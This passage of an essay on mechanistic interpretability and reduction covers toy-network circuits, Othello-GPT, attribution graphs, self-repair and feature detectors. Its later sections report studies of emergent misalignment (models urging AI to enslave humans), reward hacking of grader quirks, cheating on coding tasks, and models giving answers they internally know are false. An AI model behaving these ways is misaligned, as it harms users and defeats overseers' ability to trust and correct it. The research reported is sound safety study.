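1. It places each number on several circles. On one of them, adding 1 to the number moves the point by 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45 degrees. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2π × 14/113. Four other circles use 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14.
2. On each circle it combines the two points using a formula from school trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine. This gives the point for a + b. A point that goes past a full turn comes round again, which takes care of the remainder.
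3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. It adds up the results from the five circles and gives the answer with the highest total.

One circle isn't enough, because some wrong answers are right next to the correct one on it. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle. But on two of the other circles it is more than a quarter of a turn from the correct answer, so if all five circles count equally, its total is only about 1.4 out of 5.

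Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the weights, at only a few of the 56 possible frequencies. They tested their explanation by *ablation*, removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. For 433 of the neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained most of the activation. When they replaced these neurons' activations with the formula's values, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

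This comes close to a reduction in Nagel's sense. The bridge laws link "the number a" to particular patterns of activation, and we can use trigonometry to explain why the network adds correctly. The reduction is approximate, like most within physics, since the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

### A sudden rise with a gradual cause

Early in training, the network got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump *grokking*.

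Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for its parts in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did using only the five frequencies in the final algorithm, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. If a version had only memorised the answers, removing those frequencies should do little harm.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training pairs increasingly depended on those frequencies, while its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. The jump came only between 9,400 and about 14,000 passes, when the memorised answers disappeared. The cause seems to be *weight decay*, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training. The trigonometric circuit needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight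 decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the jump never happened.

As with induction heads, researchers explained the jump after it happened. Both measurements require knowing which frequencies the fully trained network will use. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen.

### Finding the right coordinates

Other kinds of network use similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and produces a picture of their modular sum. The generator represents the numbers as waves and combines them with trigonometric formulas.

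*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication with a prime modulus multiply by adding positions in a list. For example, when the successive powers of 3 are divided by 7, they leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. In this list 2 is second and 6 is third, so their product is the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the numbers are put in this kind of order, a few frequencies are enough to describe the network. The networks had at first appeared to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm, because researchers had looked for waves over the numbers in a different order.

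After this discovery, researchers described the same weights with different concepts, and the useful one came from a branch of mathematics much older than neural networks. So the fact that nobody has found a short mechanistic explanation of some behaviour is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Two algorithms or one?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that small changes to a network's design can produce a different algorithm for the same task. They used the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found and "Pizza" for the new one.

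A clock face with 12 hours shows how the Pizza works. The method uses the point halfway between two numbers on the rim. For 1 and 3, and also for 12 and 4, this point lies in the direction of 2. For 10 and 6 it lies in the direction of 8, at the other end of the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the halfway point is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 11 and 5, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet.

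The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues trained a network in which the attention step always gave both numbers equal weight. On each of the network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle left, the network got 32.8% of sums right, but its other circles made up for these errors. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Most of the networks that placed numbers on clean circles fell on one side or the other of a fairly sharp boundary between Clock and Pizza, and some seemed to combine the two.

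The networks appear to do the same job in different ways, like corkscrews with different mechanisms. This looks like multiple realisation of the kind that Polger and Shapiro accept.

Two papers from 2025 dispute this. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. At each frequency, the inputs to the neurons formed nearly the same flat disc in both, as the Pizza predicts. After comparing hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". In one design, where the network received the two numbers side by side and had no attention step, the inputs instead formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They regard the two shapes as members of one family because the disc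 is a flattened version of this torus.

If they are right, the account by Nanda and colleagues needs correcting at the second step. The network does compute the cosine and sine of the sum, but the multiplication happens mainly in the neurons, not in the attention step. The original account passed strict ablation tests, but these mostly checked what the network computes and showed less about how. Zhong and colleagues' two example networks may be "nearly the same", but they still differ in other respects, such as how strongly their scores depend on the distance between the two numbers.

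McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that all these networks follow a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the number to an evenly spaced set, and only one number below 91 is in both sets. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but a network can do something similar. Each neuron is active only if the answer is in a group of numbers close together on one of the circles. Combining neurons from several circles leaves only one possible answer.

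Such a general description might fit almost anything. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a simple wave satisfies their definition, so the evidence depends on whether neurons actually follow such waves. They found that neurons do in nearly all the one-layer networks, and that later layers combine these waves. The theory also makes testable predictions. It implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and in trained networks it did. For a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use the frequencies that divide 66 exactly.

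Whether this is multiple realisation depends on the level of description. At the level of weights it is, but this is uninteresting because every training run produces different weights and often different frequencies. Researchers still disagree about whether it is at the level of circuits. The finding that holds most widely describes the abstract algorithm rather than particular neurons, which supports the view that general explanations are found at higher levels.

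However, the abstract algorithm still describes what happens inside the network, and researchers discovered it by comparing neurons. It is also too general to predict which sums a damaged or half-trained network will get wrong. That requires knowing about the network's circles, because a network that relies on the Pizza method is weakest when the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle. Fodor made the same point about the special sciences, whose exceptions are explained at the lower level.

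### Proving accuracy from the weights

Nanda and colleagues compared their formula with what the network does, but didn't prove from the weights that the network answers correctly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) attempted such a proof for a simpler task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. This makes their work the most direct test of derivation so far. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

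The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, so the largest number normally gets the most weight. The network then copies whichever number has the most weight.

A proof of accuracy can ignore this mechanism and run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs. They used the mechanism to simplify the calculation, and wherever the explanation left something out, they assumed that it had the worst possible effect. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which may be lower than the true figure. They devised 102 proof strategies, tried them on all 151 networks, and checked the approach on 604 others that read lists of different lengths. Three of the strategies show the pattern:

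| Proof strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its main parts, and check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

Using the structure of the network makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. For a developer who can't test every input, the shorter proof would be well worth the slightly weaker guarantee. At least for this network, then, a derivation from the weights is useful, despite the complaint that it adds nothing. Shorter proofs needed more understanding, and among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was usually higher for networks that matched the explanation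 more closely. Researchers can therefore use the strength of a guarantee to measure how well they understand a network.

The obstacle was small errors that add up. The pattern of attention comes from multiplying several tables of weights, and a simple description of each table is nearly right. But unless we know how the leftover errors combine, we have to assume that none of them cancel. For example, a hundred errors that are each +1 or −1 at random typically add up to about 10, but to 100 in the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

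Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out, and that only the full multiplication can show that they do. If so, the cancellation is similar to weak emergence. A computer can easily do the full calculation for this network, but the problem could get much worse in a model with many layers. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens. Such arguments may be good enough for estimating average accuracy, but less so for ruling out a rare failure that an attacker is trying to cause.

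The method also needs an exact definition of success. The task "output the largest number" has one, but researchers would have to define "don't deceive the user" exactly before they could prove anything about it.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if researchers find an explanation that passes all their tests, another might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could search through the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

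There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check whether at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true and the second false, or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which method the network uses, and which parts of the network carry it out.

They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give perfect answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations that fit their activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit and over 45,000 in all. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each one perfectly passed the swapping tests of causal abstraction. Both algorithms passed, in 159 places altogether.

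As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

These results show that passing the standard tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the correct one. There may still be a fact about how the network works. A circuit that works on its own is sufficient, but the complete network may not rely on it. Similarly, either brake on a bicycle can stop it when the other's cable is cut, but this doesn't show that only one brake is normally used. Many of the 85 circuits may be overlapping parts of a single mechanism.

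The task also provides little evidence for choosing between explanations. Apart from random noise, the network has only four possible inputs, so many different operations fit the activations of any neuron. An explanation of modular addition has to fit thousands of inputs and predict the effects of many changes to the network. That should rule out far more alternatives, although nobody has counted how many remain. The dispute over the Clock shows that at least two can go unrefuted for years.

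Méloux and colleagues discuss whether we need a single explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics without trouble, because they make the same predictions despite positing different underlying quantities. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network could likewise accept more than one explanation. But a safety researcher can rarely test every input to a language model, and it matters which explanation is right if two give the same predictions for every tested input but different ones for an untested input. Méloux and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of test and requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

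None of this is a reason to replace mechanistic concepts with behavioural ones. The competing explanations all predict the same behaviour, so we can't choose between them by observing behaviour, which leaves even more possibilities open than examining the network's internals does.

### A board inside a network

Numbers and logical operations are simple concepts. A harder test is whether a network that predicts sequences of symbols develops a representation of the things the symbols are about. In the game Othello, players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. If a new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs, the trapped discs change colour. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc.

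In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, to predict the next legal move in the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. More than 99% of the moves the model predicted were legal. It could have achieved this by learning which moves tend to follow which, or by keeping track of the board.

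Li's team trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes, which use one direction in the activations for each property, were wrong more than 20% of the time about whether a square was black, white or empty. More flexible probes brought the error below 5% in the deeper layers. Later in 2023, Nanda and two colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, and these were over 99% accurate from the middle layers onwards. When the researchers changed the activations along these directions, the predicted moves changed too, so the network was using the representation. As with modular multiplication, a representation that had seemed complicated looked simple when described with different concepts, in this case the current player's and the opponent's discs instead of black and white.

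Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and recovered the board from all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one network. The models had also learned similar features.

The board is a good example of a higher-level variable. The current position and whose turn it is determine the legal moves, regardless of the order of earlier moves. So in the game itself, the position screens off the history. Whether this also holds inside the network depends on how it computes the board and what else it uses.

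Research since 2024 suggests that much of this computation is a collection of local rules. Lin and colleagues found neurons that apply rules to small parts of the board. One responds if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and then marks that part of the row as the opponent's. This rule is only approximate, because which discs are flipped depends on their colours. Their best guess was that the network reconstructs the board from many such rules, although they could not exclude a single compact algorithm working alongside them.

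Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested how widely this type of explanation applies by trying to predict each neuron's activation with a short series of yes-or-no checks on the board. In one of the later layers, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still made legal moves when they replaced well-predicted neurons with the checks, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

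They then removed only the neurons for one particular way in which a move can be legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the probability of the move to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where the move was legal in that way, compared with 8% where it was legal for a different reason. The rules matter, but in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising legal moves. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next and don't follow local rules.

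Othello-GPT therefore has a short higher-level description, "it keeps track of the board", and perhaps only a long list of rules and other mechanisms at the lower level. The short description is far more useful for predicting its moves in ordinary positions, and this raises no philosophical puzzle. But researchers can't use that description to predict where the network will make mistakes. If the network relies on rough rules, its errors should be most common in positions where several of those rules fail together, and researchers need the list to identify those positions.

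## Experiments inside large language models: circuits, features and traits

The researchers who studied Othello-GPT knew the rules of Othello and expected to find a representation of the board. A large language model has no comparable set of rules, and nobody can list its possible inputs or say in advance what it represents, so researchers have to choose where to begin. Some start with the model's parts and try to work out what they do together. Others start with something the model does, such as lying, and look for patterns in the activations that accompany it.

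### Tracing one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, starting with its parts. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital. Or Dallas and Austin might have appeared together so often in training that the model goes directly from one to the other.

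Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so a wiring diagram of the neurons would be close to unreadable. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way round this:

1. Train a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate what the neurons in every layer contribute. The one for Haiku has 30 million features. Only about 235 are active at any one token, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
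2. Run the prompt. Keep the model's own attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens that it draws on. Wherever the imitation differs from the original, add an *error node* to make up the difference.
3. Work out how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection between them. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up. If "Texas" has an activation of 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. (These numbers are invented.)
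4. Delete whatever has little influence on the answer. Deleting about nine nodes in ten typically loses only 20% of the explanation.
5. Group features with related meanings by hand into larger units, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

The result is an *attribution graph*. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". A direct connection also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step path.

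The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing "say a capital" made it continue with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

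The Texas step was predictable, but some of the other graphs surprised the researchers. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, whereas the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme at the end of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

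This is good evidence that people can find a higher-level process without looking for it. The researchers needed their existing concept of planning to recognise what they saw, but they had proposed a different hypothesis and corrected it after examining the model's parts.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even the graphs for these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

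Some of the loss comes from the transcoder's imperfect imitation of the neurons, whose output it reproduces in Haiku with a normalised error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in a smaller research model with the transcoder, without any correction, the most likely next token stayed the same only half the time. They left out easy tokens; including them would have raised the figure. Error nodes make the final answer match exactly on the prompt under study, but they have no interpretation, and sometimes they cover what researchers want to explain. In one example, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

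An imitation can also reach the right answer through different steps from the original's. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

The first version of the method did not explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

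The grouping of features by hand matters most for the question of reduction. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during", and larger transcoders produced even narrower features. So "say during" is a group of features that people put together, and its active members change from prompt to prompt. Fodor predicted much the same for the special sciences, where a useful kind would correspond only to a mixed list of lower-level kinds.

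The list still has some value because the researchers fixed their groups before they saw the intervention results, so a badly chosen group could have failed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating the unit of explanation itself as a hypothesis. It cites evidence that separate training runs of a feature-finding network yield different individual features that together span much the same region of the activations. If that holds generally, the coarser unit is more stable than the individual features, and researchers can establish this by measurement.

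### Parts that make up for each other

Removing a part of a language model to see what that part does can be misleading. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's answer, and how far that score fell when they replaced the output with the same layer's output from a different prompt.

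Removing a layer should cost at least as much as its direct contribution, since it may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. It usually cost less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple example. Suppose a part adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Then

self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3,

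which is the amount that the rest of the network has made up.

McGrath and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the network restored about 70% of the loss. A later attention layer increased its contribution, and some layers of neurons that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. Other researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate in this way from dropout, a training method that switches parts off at random, but this model was trained without dropout.

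The 70% figure does not hold in general. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) from models of several families as they processed ordinary text. They found self-repair in every family, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the prediction improved after the removal. Perhaps 30% of the repair happened without any other part taking over, because models rescale their activations before the final step. If a removal makes the total smaller, the rescaling magnifies whatever is left.

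Layers also partly reverse each other's changes when nothing has been removed from the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the activations, using a measure that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the measure averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4, which means that each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. The pattern was absent at the start of training and grew stronger during it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a detector that finds "the tests passed" at one layer of a coding agent might be picking up a candidate that the next layer removes.

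Self-repair is multiple realisation inside a single network. "The model recalls that Wagner played baseball" can stay true while different layers do the recalling, so in this respect the higher-level description is more stable than a description of any one layer. But McGrath and colleagues found that the compensation was quite local. One attention layer took over, and the other attention layers hardly changed. This back-up is itself a mechanism, and researchers discovered it by measuring parts. Self-repair does rule out the common inference that a model doesn't use a part if removing it makes no difference.

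### Sparse autoencoders against probes

A *sparse autoencoder* is another tool for finding features without deciding beforehand what they should be. It approximates a layer's activations c as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large stock:

c ≈ β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₖvₖ,

where each v is a direction and each β is how strongly it is active. People look afterwards at the texts that activate each direction and give it a name. A linear probe works the other way round. Researchers start with a concept, label examples of it, and find the one direction that best separates them.

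In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on a practical task, detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. The training data contained both harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests used tricks to get around a model's safeguards, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful-looking sentence. They then tested the detectors on new kinds of request and new tricks.

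The researchers expected the autoencoder to do better on this second set. If its features correspond to the model's real concepts, a detector that uses only a few of them should ignore accidental patterns in the training data. But the linear probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

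Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, and may depend on the values of whoever labels the examples. They also suggest that the model may have the concept but the autoencoder may miss it. They have some evidence for this, because a linear probe did slightly worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the original activations. The reconstruction had therefore lost relevant information.

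Parallel work has mostly produced similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many more datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that simple methods matched the autoencoders even on tasks that seemed to suit autoencoders.

The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated their two sets of requests responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a detector could have scored well by responding to punctuation. Smith and colleagues fixed the data before training the probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the probe that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods could also have found flaws of this kind.

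To detect a concept that people already have, it therefore helps to start from that concept. But the probe finds a direction that correlates with the labels whether or not the model represents harmful intent as a single concept, so it doesn't provide an explanation.

### Starting from honesty

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) turned the approach of starting from the concept into a general method, which Hendrycks and Hiscott later recommended in AI Frontiers. The paper cites Anderson's *More Is Different* for the view that complex systems need units of analysis suited to their own level, and it uses patterns of activity across many neurons as its units rather than individual neurons and circuits.

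To find a direction for honesty, researchers write pairs of prompts that are alike except that one calls for honesty and the other doesn't. They record the activations for both and subtract one from the other. Then they find the direction v along which these differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. For a new text x, the score is the weighted sum

activations(x) · v.

Researchers can also add v to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, to see whether the model becomes more or less honest.

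Zou and colleagues tested a direction for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. They compared it with choosing the answer whose wording had the highest probability under the model, and with prompting the model to rate how true each answer was.

| Model | Most likely wording | Model's own rating | Truthfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
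| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

They conclude that the larger models are often dishonest, meaning that they have the right answer internally but give a wrong one. For the largest model, though, asking it to rate the answers achieves about three-quarters of the improvement, so much of the apparent dishonesty comes from a scoring method that rewards familiar wording. The result for the smallest model is more striking, because reading its activations helps but asking it to rate the answers hardly does.

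Zou and colleagues, like Hendrycks and Hiscott, treat networks' robustness to losing whole layers as evidence against explanations in terms of circuits. But such explanations can include back-ups.

Here the trait concept came first, because the prompts contain the word itself or an instruction to act it out. The method can't find a trait that nobody has thought to name. Zou and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that a direction carries a concept: the direction predicts the concept, changing it changes the behaviour, erasing it impairs the behaviour, and restoring it brings the behaviour back. Their own experiments mostly provide the first two.

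### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that *fine-tuning* a model, or training it further on a narrow set of examples, could give it a trait that nobody intended. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security holes and no warning about them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

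Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it for a class on computer security. Because the code in this second control was identical, the code alone can't explain the difference. The answers implied different things about the assistant, which was helping a teacher in one case and harming an unsuspecting customer in the other, and a description in terms of character captures that difference.

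Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They used 44 test questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

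The effect doesn't require safety training, since a version of GPT-4o without it changed in much the same way. It doesn't require examples to copy either. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. A reward is only a number, so it can't convey much about how to be malicious. They infer that the model already had a suitable representation, which training made use of.

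The effect was also easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning had rebuilt the model's values from scratch.

### A toxic persona

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on ordinary text. They compared each feature's activation before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They added each one to the original model's activations and picked the ten that most increased misalignment without making the answers incoherent. Subtracting the same features made the misaligned models behave better.

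The strongest of the ten, which they called the *toxic persona* feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to attempts to get round a model's safeguards by asking it to play a part. Several others respond to sarcasm or satire. The reasoning of the misaligned o3-mini models sometimes referred openly to such a persona, for example a "bad boy".

The features came from the parts in one sense, because the autoencoder learned them without any labels for good or bad. But Wang and colleagues selected them with a test of misalignment. To check how much this mattered, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still among the top 100. Someone could feasibly have spotted them by reading a hundred descriptions, but showing what they cause still needed the test.

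The search also changed the concept of "misalignment", which turned out to cover several things, much as "jade" in Kim's example covers two minerals. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas adding one of the satire features did lead to factual errors. Different training sets activated different mixtures of features, and no fine-tuned model's behavior could be predicted from a single feature. An engineer who knows only that a model is "misaligned" would therefore not know which errors to expect.

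Wang and colleagues also report that the toxic persona feature perfectly separates the misaligned models from the others, but they had chosen the feature partly because it rose in misaligned models. Training on mixtures of good and bad data gave stronger evidence. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Broad misalignment appeared only at higher proportions, around 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0%, yet the feature was more active and the model was more deceptive in other tests. The activations therefore distinguished between models with the same score on the behavioural test.

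Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with the rest of their behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this on four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features linked to the assistant's identity. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

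### Persona vectors and the choice of a character

Runjin Chen and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), automated the search for traits. A user supplies the name of a trait and a short description. A language model then writes instructions to show the trait and instructions to avoid it. The *persona vector* is the average difference in activations between answers given under the two sets of instructions. The paper concentrates on evil, flattery and making things up, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

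They fine-tuned these models on a range of datasets and measured how far each model's activations moved along each vector. Movement along a trait's vector predicted how strongly the trait appeared in the model's answers, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). They could also estimate the change before fine-tuning by comparing the model's activations on the training answers with its activations on the answers it would have given itself.

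Those correlations are weaker support for a bridge law between traits and directions than they appear, because the vector for one trait also predicted the *other* traits, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. Bad traits tended to rise together in these experiments, so each vector may partly measure a general change for the worse. Behavioural tests can have the same problem. If tests for flattery and malice always give similar results, they don't show that the model has two separate traits.

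Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, turns these findings into a general theory. According to this theory, a language model first learns to produce many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict how training will generalise, we should ask what kind of character would give the answers that training rewards. The theory explains Betley's second control well, since someone who writes insecure code for a class need not be malicious.

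This higher-level theory makes predictions without mentioning weights, so it is the best candidate so far for an autonomous level of description. One case in Lindsey and colleagues' study both supports the theory and shows its limits. Other researchers had trained a model to get high scores from the system that graded its answers by exploiting what it had learned about that system's quirks. A feature for those quirks was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. The aim had become attached to the assistant character. The model even exploited quirks it had never been rewarded for exploiting, such as a tendency to favor poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

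The model also recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, a quirk that training had rewarded directly. In the graph, the features for the grader's quirks contributed only weakly. Features for herbs and other recipe matters had stronger paths to "chocolate", and these paths did not involve the aim of pleasing anyone. So the model had both an aim that spread to new cases and a habit formed by repetition. From the outside, both look like pleasing the grader. Removing the aim would not remove the habit, although it did change this answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables".

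### Telling a reduction from a guided search

Most of these experiments started with the concept of a trait and then looked for its mechanism. As with molecular structure, this is a reason to let higher-level concepts guide the search for mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the trait is irreducible.

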